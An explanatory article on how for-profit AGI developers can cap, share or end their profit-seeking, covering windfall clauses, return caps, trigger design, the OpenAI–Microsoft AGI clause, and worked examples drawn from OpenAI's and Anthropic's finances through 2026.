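# Exit plans for for-profit AGI developers: how a company can cap, share or end its profit-seeking if it succeeds too well

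## What an exit plan is and which problems it addresses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, though contracts and companies define it differently. The companies trying to build it mostly use investors' money. An exit plan is such a company's advance commitment to limit, share or end its profit-seeking, or to pass control of the company to someone else, if a stated event occurs. In the best-known example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, limited what investors and employees could earn from its new "capped-profit" company and assigned everything above the limit to a nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). This arrangement lasted until October 2025.

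Investors use "exit" differently, to mean selling their shares to a buyer or on a stock exchange. Such a sale replaces some of the company's owners, but the company still seeks profit.

Ordinary corporate giving also differs from an exit plan, because the company decides the amount as it goes along and usually keeps it modest. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which proposes that AI companies bind themselves to give away a set share of any extremely large profits, reports that the largest corporate donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave $446.7 million in cash. Founders' personal pledges are a form of giving too. The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Their gift may turn out to be enormous, but the pledge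 doesn't limit what the company may earn or what its other shareholders may keep.

A temporary pause on its own is not an exit plan either. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A company that keeps this promise delays its profits but doesn't change who collects them. A permanent stop, however, can be part of an exit plan.

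### The right to the money and the right to choose the directors

A share in a company normally gives its owner two rights. One is a claim on the company's profits and on whatever value remains after it has paid its debts. The other is a vote to elect the board of directors, the small group that appoints the chief executive and makes the biggest decisions. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss calls these economic rights and control rights, and treats the choice of legal entity as separate from both.

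In the simplest company, a tenth of the shares brings a tenth of the profits and a tenth of the votes. But a company's charter, its founding document, can separate the right to profits from the right to vote. Bostrom (2025) illustrates this in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* with several classes of share that all have a claim on profits but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If a company has issued 999 one-vote shares and a single 1,000-vote share, and every share earns the same, the owner of the 1,000-vote share receives 0.1% of the profits and casts just over half the votes.

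Real companies also separate money from votes. Each of Anthropic's seven founders holds about 3.2% of its ordinary Class A stock after the listing, but together they vote one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A second special share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake. An exit plan can therefore move the money, the votes or both, and anyone judging a plan should ask which, because a company can give away nearly all its profits while the same people go on running it.

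Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit rather than their own, no matter who elects them. In an ordinary company they owe it to the shareholders, who can enforce it by suing or by voting the directors out. The duty leaves directors more discretion than people often assume. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that American courts do not second-guess business decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest.

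A nonprofit has no shareholders, but it may own or control a for-profit company. The nonprofit's board must serve its charitable purpose, and typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce that duty. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. In a trust, a person or company transfers property to trustees, who must manage it for named beneficiaries or, in a purpose trust, for a declared purpose. If the property is voting shares, the trustees cast the votes.

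### Four incentive problems

The simplest reason for an exit plan is that the gains from AGI might go to very few people. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that automation raises the return to capital, and that few people own most of the capital. In the United States, according to Bostrom, the richest 1% hold about 35% of all wealth but 54% of publicly traded shares. If machines take over work that now earns wages, income moves from wage earners to the smaller group of people who own capital, and if a single developer earns most of that income, the group is smaller still. All of this assumes that AGI produces extreme profits. Bostrom notes that if several AGI companies compete, competition could remove a substantial part of those profits. Customers would then get the benefit, and a company that had promised to share its profits would have little to share.

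A different problem is that a risk can be worth taking for shareholders but not for society as a whole. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, their possible gain has no ceiling, and much of the harm from an accident falls on people who own nothing in the company. Suppose a developer can either test a system for another year, which will certainly leave its shareholders with $200 billion, or release it now. Immediate release has a 50% chance of bringing them $600 billion and a 50% chance of causing an accident that wipes out the company and does $2 trillion of damage to everyone else. The shareholders prefer immediate release because it brings them $300 billion on average. But it also does an average of $1 trillion of damage to everyone else, for a net loss of $700 billion.

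If the shareholders' total return is capped at $200 billion, immediate release is worth only $100 billion to them, and they would rather wait. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives this reasoning for the company's cap, saying that without one the company would have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and might deploy something catastrophically dangerous. But a cap of $500 billion would not change the shareholders' decision, because immediate release would be worth $250 billion to them. Weiss adds that a cap can also work against safety, because owners with little left to gain may oppose safety spending that costs money today and brings benefits later.

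Another problem is that the people AGI would affect have no vote in the companies building it unless they own shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains why the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales doubt that shareholders in widely held public companies would vote as citizens. If a bidder offers a high price for the shares because it intends to drop a costly social commitment, each small shareholder knows that one vote will not settle the matter, feels no responsibility for the outcome, and sells. The board expects this and drops the commitment itself to avoid losing the company to the bidder. Hart and Zingales call the result "amoral drift".

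The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that this theory is too narrow for AI, and gives a good example. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, no shareholder could vote the board out. But employees with equity threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor and supplier, and Altman was back within days. A plan that takes votes away from shareholders removes one source of pressure towards profit but leaves others in place.

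The last problem, commitment, affects every exit plan, whichever of the other three problems it is meant to solve. A promise to give up extreme profits costs little while success is unlikely and a great deal once it has happened. O'Keefe and colleagues give an example in 2010 dollars. A company makes such a promise in 2019, with what they call an optimistic 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. If it succeeds, it must give away about $488 billion a year from then on. Discounted to 2019 at 10% a year, those payments are worth about $65 billion. Multiplying by the 1% chance of success gives an expected cost of about $650 million, some 60% more than Gilead gave in 2015.

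That discounting looks too heavy. At the same rate, a perpetual $488 billion a year starting in 2061 is worth about $98 billion in 2019, so with a 1% chance of winning, the expected cost is about $980 million. The argument still easily holds after this correction. The company takes on an expected cost of under $1 billion when it signs, but if it wins, it owes $488 billion every year, and its directors have that much to gain each year by finding a way out.

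Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reached a more hopeful result by modeling firms that race to build advanced AI. These firms benefit from joining a windfall clause under a wide range of conditions, and they rarely wish to withdraw even after learning each other's capabilities. But the temptation described above begins when a firm has beaten its rivals, not when it learns how capable they are.

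### The four parts of a plan

Whatever its legal form, an exit plan has to settle four things:

1. The trigger, meaning the event or measurement that brings the plan into force. It might be a level of profit, a multiple of the sum invested, or a finding that AGI exists.
2. What changes hands: money, votes, or the right to go on operating the technology at all.
3. The recipient, such as a nonprofit, a trust, a government or the public directly.
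4. Entrenchment, the legal provisions that make the commitment hard for those it binds to amend or remove.

OpenAI's 2019 plan had all four parts, at least on paper. For first-round investors, the trigger was a return of 100 times their investment. Any excess went to the nonprofit, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on matters where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. But in the same announcement, OpenAI reserved the freedom to "update our implementation as the world changes", which greatly weakened the fourth part, entrenchment. Entrenchment is the only part that directly addresses the commitment problem. It is also the easiest to neglect, because when the plan is drafted nobody yet has much reason to break the promise.

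### The case against having a plan

Building AGI costs more than any charity has been able to supply. The Information reported that OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027 (cited in CNA, *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, 2026). According to The Tech Portal's account of Anthropic's prospectus, the company had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. Investors supply such sums because they hope to profit. Weiss argues that unusual corporate structures may drive away the capital and skilled staff that responsible development needs, and a company that cannot raise money leaves AGI development to companies that have made no promises about their profits.

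Anthropic's listing counts against the strongest version of this worry, because it raised $81.3 billion from investors who knew they could not outvote the founders or the trust. But their willingness to give up control is not evidence that they would have accepted a cap on their returns.

Critics also say that existing tools are enough. Bostrom would rather rely on property rights, wide international shareholding and government regulation than on "some novel ad hoc governance scheme". Anyone with savings could buy shares, governments could tax the profits, and the host government could block products it judged unsafe. Weiss says that company law already gives directors of an ordinary corporation wide discretion to put safety first. Another problem is that a company's limits on itself do not bind its rivals. *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*,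 a paper in *Management Science*, models a case in which safe AGI products are possible and public-spirited funders are willing to pay for them. In that model, the developer they set up still cannot minimize the harm from for-profit firms' unrestricted products.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall than a private promise, but they argue that a promise needs the agreement of individual firms rather than political majorities, and that it can send money abroad, which most taxes do not. *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that taxes may prove insufficient if a few laboratories collect windfall profits as monopolists. Bostrom's proposal also has some internal tension, because it relies on taxes to spread the gains but asks governments to reassure investors by pledging not to impose confiscatory taxes on the AGI company. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Open Global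 Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues that such a pledge leaves plenty of room for lower taxes, such as an extra 10% on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion. Even if so, a legislature would still have to pass the tax after the company had become very rich, so the government would have a commitment problem too.

These objections apply to some exit plans more than others. The argument about rivals is a serious objection to relying on an exit plan to keep the world safe, but a much weaker one to a plan meant to share the proceeds. Similarly, the argument about funding is a strong objection to a low cap, but a weak one to a promise that takes effect only at profits no investor is counting on.

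### Who owned the leading developers at the end of 2026

OpenAI had put off a stock-market listing and was still private. In November it raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had all committed tens of billions of dollars earlier in the year. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints OpenAI's board, held equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November at $83 each, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion, counting all options and similar claims. At that price, Amazon and Google each held a stake worth more than $100 billion. Elon Musk's xAI had merged into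 SpaceX, whose own listing in June concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory were parts of much larger listed companies, so an investor who wanted a share of their profits had to buy stock in the whole parent company, including its advertising business.

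## Choosing the event that triggers the plan

An exit plan takes effect only when its trigger fires. If that happens too early, the company loses investors whose money it still needs, and if it happens too late, the company may already be rich enough to get out of the plan. A drafter can choose among five kinds of trigger: a multiple of the sum invested, profit as a share of the world economy, the company's valuation, a declared level of AI capability, or a calendar date.

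### What each trigger measures and how it fails

OpenAI's 2019 plan used a multiple of the sum invested as its trigger. The company's accountants calculate it from records of what each investor has paid in and received, and each investor can check the result. Investors reach the trigger at different times. Suppose one investor buys in when a company is worth $1 billion and another when it is worth $500 billion. If the company reaches $1 trillion without issuing new shares, the first investor's stake has grown 1,000 times and the second's has doubled. The multiple therefore measures an investor's return and is only a loose measure of the company's power.

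If only cash from the company counts toward the trigger, a company that pays no dividends may never reach it. Investors can also receive money through supply contracts. Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its supplier, and in October 2025 OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure cloud services (Microsoft, 2025). That money pays for a real service, but a plan needs some way to stop inflated prices in such contracts from becoming hidden returns. The sum invested can also be disputed, because someone has to assign a value to contributions that aren't cash. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports expert testimony that a 2023 agreement credited OpenAI's nonprofit with an investment of $60.8 million in the form of intellectual property.

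O'Keefe and colleagues' windfall clause instead compares a company's annual profit with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. Auditors certify the profit, and bodies such as the World Bank estimate gross world product some months after the year ends. Because the threshold is a percentage of gross world product, it rises with inflation and growth. If gross world product is $120 trillion, a threshold of 1% means a profit of $1.2 trillion a year, far more than any company has ever earned. So this trigger takes effect very late, and it may never do so, because competition could hold profits down or a developer could gain great power by using its best systems in-house instead of selling them.

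A company can also avoid the trigger by moving the profit elsewhere. Suppose the developer that signed the promise licenses its model to a sister company for $10 billion a year, and the sister company earns $1.5 trillion with it. The developer's own profit stays below $10 billion, so the trigger doesn't fire. The usual remedy is to count the profit of the whole corporate group, so the parent company (Alphabet, in Google DeepMind's case) has to sign too. Group accounts still leave out companies that the same people own separately, so the contract has to cover those as well.

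Reinvestment is harder to deal with because it is usually legitimate. A developer with revenue of $2 trillion could spend all of it on researchers and rented computers to train the next model, and report no profit. Spending the money on its own data centers would lower that year's profit by less, because accountants spread the cost of buildings and chips over the years they are used. A plan could measure revenue instead of profit, but then a company with thin margins might owe money it doesn't have.

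Valuation would trigger the plan earliest of the three financial measures, because investors pay today for profits they expect years from now. The stock market prices a listed company every trading day, but a private company's valuation comes from its latest funding round, and the company and a few investors can agree on a price just below the trigger or delay the round. A company valued at $2 trillion may also have little cash, because that figure can come from the sale of a small fraction of its shares. A valuation trigger therefore suits a plan that transfers shares or votes much better than one that requires cash. Averaging the price over several months would stop a brief spike from triggering the plan.

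Unlike these figures, a capability trigger measures what the AI can do. It can fire while a system exists only inside the laboratory, but somebody has to judge whether it has fired. OpenAI's 2019 contract with Microsoft defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* says that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and raises the question of whether anyone could apply such a test before people use the system in the real world.

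The word "most" is also ambiguous. Suppose a system beats people at all office work and no manual work, and office workers earn 60% of wages but hold 40% of jobs. The system passes the test if "most" is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by jobs. A company that wanted to avoid a finding that its system had passed could have a person approve each step, so that the system was not "highly autonomous", or divide the work among several specialized models.

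A calendar date needs no measurement, and nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But it isn't tied to success, so it might arrive while the company is still losing money, or years after the company has come to dominate the economy. Owners who know the date can also rush to take their gains before it. Dates are most useful as a backstop in case the company suppresses another trigger.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

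The most important real test of a capability trigger is a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The clause was meant to limit the commercial rights of OpenAI's largest investor to the technology, though it would not have ended OpenAI's own profit-seeking. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI said that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse if OpenAI reached AGI, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI (Fortune, 2025), so the decision lay with its nonprofit board.

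Some Microsoft executives objected from the start that the clause was arbitrary and unenforceable. *OpenAI's Future with Microsoft Hangs on the Limits of AI Intelligence* (Jin, 2025) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, accepted it because the company was so far behind on AI. Microsoft's bargaining position improved as OpenAI came to need more money, and the clause changed with it.

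In 2023 the two companies reportedly added a financial test. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage that Willison quotes, that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The systems had to be able to earn that money, but OpenAI did not need to have earned it already. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the financial test was added to the older one about outperforming humans and did not replace it. The common shorthand "AGI means $100 billion in profit" gets both points wrong.

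The $100 billion figure is hard to confirm. The 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, predates the reported change. According to testimony in the same trial, reported by Luciano-Adams, the target returns under the 2023 agreement were $275 billion for all investors together, including $92 billion for Microsoft. The $100 billion would fit if it covered Microsoft and a few other early investors, but that is a guess. Microsoft's target was also due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the AGI threshold rose with it, $100 billion in 2025 would have become $207 billion by 2029.

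The financial test protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, but it made the clause much less useful to everyone else. A system could transform the economy, or cause a disaster, long before it could earn investors their maximum return.

Accounts also differ on what an AGI finding would have changed after 2023. Musk's lawyer said in court that the 2023 agreement already gave Microsoft access to AGI, and a source told The Information that Microsoft would get whatever OpenAI developed by 2030. Yet Jin reported in June 2025 that Microsoft was still trying to remove the clause or secure exclusive access after AGI. Perhaps Microsoft already had access and stood to lose only its exclusivity.

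In October 2025, as part of OpenAI's recapitalization, the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI. An independent expert panel would now have to verify any declaration. Microsoft set out what would follow:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and Azure's exclusive right to offer it to software developers, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would go on paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.
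- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and would include models built after AGI.

The panel improved on the earlier arrangement, but it could only verify a declaration after OpenAI had made one. Microsoft did not announce who would sit on the panel, who would choose them or what test they would apply.

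The panel lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms, under which Microsoft's license to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in force, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported its removal as fact. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI no longer has a formal duty to announce that it has reached AGI.

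The immediate reason for the new talks was that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract, according to The Decoder. This had little to do with AGI. The revision was at least the third since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Both companies had confirmed a capability trigger in February, but in April they replaced it with two calendar dates and a cap.

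### What happens when an interested party decides

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, because under the October 2025 terms a verified declaration would have ended its revenue payments and Microsoft's exclusivity. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, which was reasonable whatever OpenAI intended. OpenAI never made the declaration, but the power to make one was useful in negotiations.

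Most exit plans instead give the company a reason to delay declaring AGI, because the declaration would end its profits or its independence. The company could honestly say that AGI is still a few years off, since people who want a conclusion can usually find a reading of "most economically valuable work" that supports it. The dispute between OpenAI and Microsoft is therefore good evidence that a self-declared trigger causes conflict, but Microsoft feared that the declaration would come too early, while a drafter should mostly worry that it will come too late.

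OpenAI and Microsoft could also bargain away any protection the clause gave the public, because they were the only parties to the contract and could amend it whenever they both wanted to. Supporters could still see the clause as a way to keep AGI out of the hands of a single corporation.

A court could decide instead, but the Musk trial offers little evidence of how well it would do so. The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* describes AGI as ever-present in the case but rarely discussed directly. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, stopped both sides from discussing AGI's risks in detail because the question before the jury was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. A judge applying an AGI clause could not avoid the subject so easily. The court would need expert witnesses, and each side would find some who supported its position.

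### A worked example: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic makes a good test case because it published detailed accounts in October 2026 with the prospectus for its stock-market listing. The thresholds below are illustrative and do not come from Anthropic. The profit threshold again assumes a gross world product of $120 trillion.

| Trigger | Illustrative threshold | Anthropic's position at the end of 2026 | Fired? |
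|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the sum invested | 100 times, counting only dividends | Expects to pay no dividend in the foreseeable future | No |
| Profit | 1% of gross world product, or $1.2 trillion a year | Operating income of $974 million in the second quarter | No |
| Valuation | $1 trillion | $965 billion in May, about $1.5 trillion at the listing price in November | Yes |
| Capability | The definition in OpenAI's 2019 contract | Nobody has the job of deciding | Unknown |
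| Date | 1 January 2030 | | No |

Whether a profit trigger takes effect depends heavily on how the contract defines profit. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). But $72.4 billion of that loss involved no cash, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Anthropic had raised money through notes and similar contracts that convert into shares. These became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat the increase as a loss to the company. Without this non-cash loss, the net loss would have been $8.4 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $3.9 billion of positive cash flow over the same six months and calls the company profitable.

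So investors' growing confidence moved Anthropic closer to a valuation trigger and further from a net-profit trigger. The choice of measure makes no difference at a threshold of $1.2 trillion, because four quarters like the second would bring in less than $4 billion of operating income, which would have to grow about 300 times to reach the threshold. But at a threshold of $3 billion, the company would have met the trigger on some measures and come nowhere near it on others.

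The multiple depends just as much on how it is defined. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing. In May the company was worth less than seven times that sum, so its investors as a group were far below a 100-fold return. But an investor who bought in when the company was worth $5 billion, and whose percentage holding was later halved by new share issues, would have had a stake worth 150 times the original investment at the listing price. If paper value counts, that investor has met the trigger, but no one who first invested in 2026 has.

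The May valuation was 3.5% below $1 trillion. If a plan with a $1 trillion trigger had been in force, the company and its new investors would have had good reason to agree on a price just below it. A $2 trillion trigger would have raised a different problem, because the shares opened above that level on the first day of trading and then fell back.

Capability is the hardest trigger to judge. At the second-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $46 billion a year, about 0.04% of gross world product. This is only weak evidence that its systems don't yet do most economically valuable work better than people, because customers take time to adopt a new system and a developer can hold one back. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the core business plan is to have AI improve AI. If that works, a capability trigger could fire while profits were still hundreds of times too small to fire the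 profit trigger.

### Choices for the drafter

The right trigger depends on what the plan does. A profit trigger suits a promise to give away cash, because a company that owes a share of its profits has money to pay it. A valuation trigger can transfer shares or votes years before a profit trigger would. A plan to stop work, or to put someone else in charge before a dangerous release, needs a capability trigger, even though one is hard to define. OpenAI's Charter uses a capability trigger for its promise to stop competing if another suitable project comes close to AGI.

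A drafter can also combine triggers, so that the plan takes effect when either one fires or only when both do. Suppose each of two triggers has a 30% chance of failing to fire when it should, and the failures are independent. A plan that needs both triggers will fail 51% of the time, while a plan that needs only one will fail 9% of the time. But a plan that needs only one will also have more false alarms. If each trigger has a 10% chance of firing when it shouldn't, again independently, the chance of a false alarm is 19% when either trigger is enough and 1% when both are needed. Real failures won't be fully independent, since a company that hides its profits may also hide its best model, so the advantage of needing only one trigger will be smaller than in this example.

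The OpenAI–Microsoft contract has used both kinds of trigger, one that requires two conditions together and one that requires either. The reported 2023 definition required both capability and earning power, which suited the investor. The October 2025 terms ended Microsoft's research rights when AGI was verified or in 2030, whichever came first, so that OpenAI could be sure of getting those rights back. For an exit plan, requiring either condition is usually better when the consequence is mild or reversible, but investors may accept a severe consequence only if both conditions are required.

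The plan can also come into force in stages. The company might have to appoint an outside panel, and give it access to unreleased models, once its valuation reaches $1 trillion. A finding by that panel might then trigger a transfer of control, and an extreme level of profit might start the payments. That way, the company would set up the panel before there was anything for it to find, and while no one stood to lose a fortune from its members' judgment.

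If outsiders are to decide, the plan needs more detail than Microsoft and OpenAI announced in 2025. It should say who appoints and pays the panel, how members leave, what test they apply and which internal systems they can examine. It should also let them start an inquiry without waiting for a declaration by the company. Investors will object that outsiders know less than the company does and could end hundreds of billions of dollars in profits by mistake. That is a fair reason to allow an appeal or a second panel, but not to give the decision back to the company.

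A default rule can cover the case where no one declares that AGI has been reached. The contract could presume that AGI has been reached as of a fixed date, say 1 January 2032, unless the panel finds otherwise, and could apply that presumption immediately if the company denies the panel access. The company would then have to prove that its systems fall short of AGI, which would give it a strong reason to let the panel test them.

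## Capping investors' returns

A return cap limits how much an investor or employee can receive from a company, usually to a multiple of the amount invested. Most of the practical evidence about these caps comes from OpenAI's capped-profit company.

### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with $1 billion in pledged donations. By 2019 it expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so OpenAI created a for-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money and give employees a stake. The nonprofit's board controlled the partnership. By 2024 OpenAI Global, a limited liability company, filled the same role, according to Weiss.

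Investors, employees and the nonprofit all had claims on OpenAI's profits. Each investor negotiated a cap on returns in advance. In the first round, whose investors included Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, the cap was 100 times the investment, so anyone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. OpenAI called this multiple "commensurate with the risks in front of us". Payouts were not guaranteed. The directors without a stake decided on them, and investors agreed in writing that the mission came first, even if they lost their whole investment.

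The order of payment is less clear. OpenAI announced that returns above each investor's cap would go to the nonprofit, but did not explain whether this would happen at once or only after every other investor had also reached a cap. For example, two investors might each receive half of every payout until they reach their caps of $1 billion and $6 billion. If the company pays out $4 billion and the excess goes straight to the nonprofit, the investors receive $1 billion and $2 billion, and the nonprofit receives $1 billion. If the nonprofit must wait until both investors reach their caps, the investors receive $1 billion and $3 billion, and the nonprofit gets nothing. Once total payouts reach $12 billion, the order no longer matters, because both investors have reached their caps either way.

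Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model* describes an order in which the earliest investors and employees are paid first, then Microsoft, and the nonprofit receives what is left. Sacra is a secondary source, so this order is plausible but unconfirmed. The Decoder reported that Microsoft had a claim to about 49% of OpenAI's profits.

OpenAI said in 2019 that it expected to give later investors lower multiples. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Weiss cites a rumor that Microsoft's first $1 billion, invested in 2019, was capped at 20 times. The rumor fits the $92 billion target for Microsoft disclosed in testimony at the Musk trial. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in all, so if the first billion could return $20 billion, the other $12 billion or so could return $72 billion, or six times the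 investment. This estimate relies on a rumor and rounded sums, but it is consistent with Altman's remark.

The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged the change when the online post appeared. Trial testimony later gave the same rate for Microsoft's target, so their reports are probably right about Microsoft, but it is uncertain whether every investor had the same term. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment becomes 249 times after five increases, 619 times after ten and 3,834 times after twenty.

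OpenAI never published a full list of its caps. The only one known publicly, which limited investors to 100 times their investment, applied only to the first round. The terms for employees are especially unclear. One online post more accurately describes OpenAI as "a company that tends to negotiate profit caps with investors" rather than a capped-profit company.

### When a cap takes effect

Whether a cap matters depends on how much the company was worth when the investor bought in. Say an investor pays a sum *I* when the company is worth *V₀*, counting the new money, and accepts a cap of *m* times. The investor owns the fraction *I/V₀*. When the company is worth *V*, the stake is worth *I × V/V₀*, and the most the investor can receive is *m × I*. The cap therefore binds when

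*V > m × V₀*.

The company value at which the cap binds does not depend on the sum invested. If the company later issues new shares and the investor's percentage falls to a fraction *d* of what it was, the cap binds at a higher value, *m × V₀/d*.

The figures below are illustrative, although the multiples resemble OpenAI's.

| | Early investor | Late investor |
|---|---|---|
| Sum invested | $10 million | $1 billion |
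| Company's value at entry | $2 billion | $150 billion |
| Cap | 100 times, or $1 billion | 6 times, or $6 billion |
| Company's value at which the cap binds | $200 billion | $900 billion |
| The same, if new shares cut the investor's percentage by a third | $300 billion | $1.35 trillion |

The late investor's cap is a much lower multiple, but the company has to grow far larger before the investor reaches it. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*, put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in March 2026, and by November it had reached $1.25 trillion. Under the old terms, and ignoring new shares, the early investor's stake would have been worth $4.26 billion in March, with $3.26 billion of that going to the nonprofit. The late investor would have been below the cap in March and above it in November. If new shares had reduced the late investor's percentage by a third, the stake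 would still have been below the cap in November.

A cap that rises by 20% a year limits how fast an investor can earn money, but not the total. If the company's value grows by 20% a year or less, an investor who has not yet reached the cap never will. After ten increases, the late investor's cap would take effect only if the company were worth more than $5.6 trillion.

### Testing the effect on incentives

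A cap changes the incentives of both the investors and whoever receives the returns above it. Suppose one strategy returns 50 times the investment for certain, and another has a 10% chance of returning 1,000 times the investment and a 90% chance of returning nothing. The table shows the average result of each, in multiples of the investment.

| | Sure return | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Investors without a cap | 50 | 100 |
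| Investors with a 100-times cap | 50 | 10 |
| Nonprofit, if investors have the cap | 0 | 90 |

The cap makes investors prefer the sure return, as OpenAI intended, and any cap below 500 times would do the same in this example. But a 100-times cap doesn't affect bets with smaller payoffs, so investors offered a sure 5 times their money or a 10% chance of 100 times still choose the gamble.

In the bottom row of the table, the nonprofit receives nothing from the sure return, because 50 times is below the cap, but it receives an average of 90 from the gamble. A cap moves the financial reason to gamble from the investors to whoever owns the residual, which is what remains after all the capped claims. At OpenAI, the nonprofit owned the residual and also controlled the company, so the design was safe only if the nonprofit's directors put the mission ahead of its income. They had a legal duty to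 do so, but no cap could ensure that they would.

### Strategic investors and nervous owners

Weiss doubts that caps change behavior much, partly because many AI investors want something other than dividends. Deals that included corporate investors, mainly companies like Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Amazon, accounted for 89.7% of the capital invested in generative AI startups in 2023. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology. A company that invests for early access may push for faster development however low its cap is.

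Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue shows how much an investor can earn through contracts separate from its investment. In 2026 the two companies reportedly limited these payments to $38 billion. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* says the change would save OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030. On that estimate, the older terms would have brought Microsoft about $135 billion, more than its $92 billion target as an investor. If none of the revenue share counted toward the target, the cap on investment returns covered less than half of what Microsoft stood to receive. Weiss also gives the example of Altman, since OpenAI reportedly did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which he had an interest, including the fusion startup Helion.

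A well-drafted cap can deal with some of this by counting revenue payments and any above-market part of a supply contract toward the limit, and by requiring directors without a conflict of interest to approve such contracts. Early access to technology is much harder to price, so Weiss's objection still holds there. However, the 89.7% figure covers all the money in each deal, including money from ordinary funds that invested alongside a corporation. Even if Weiss is right about incentives, an investor who profits through other channels still can't keep equity returns above the cap, so the nonprofit still gets the excess.

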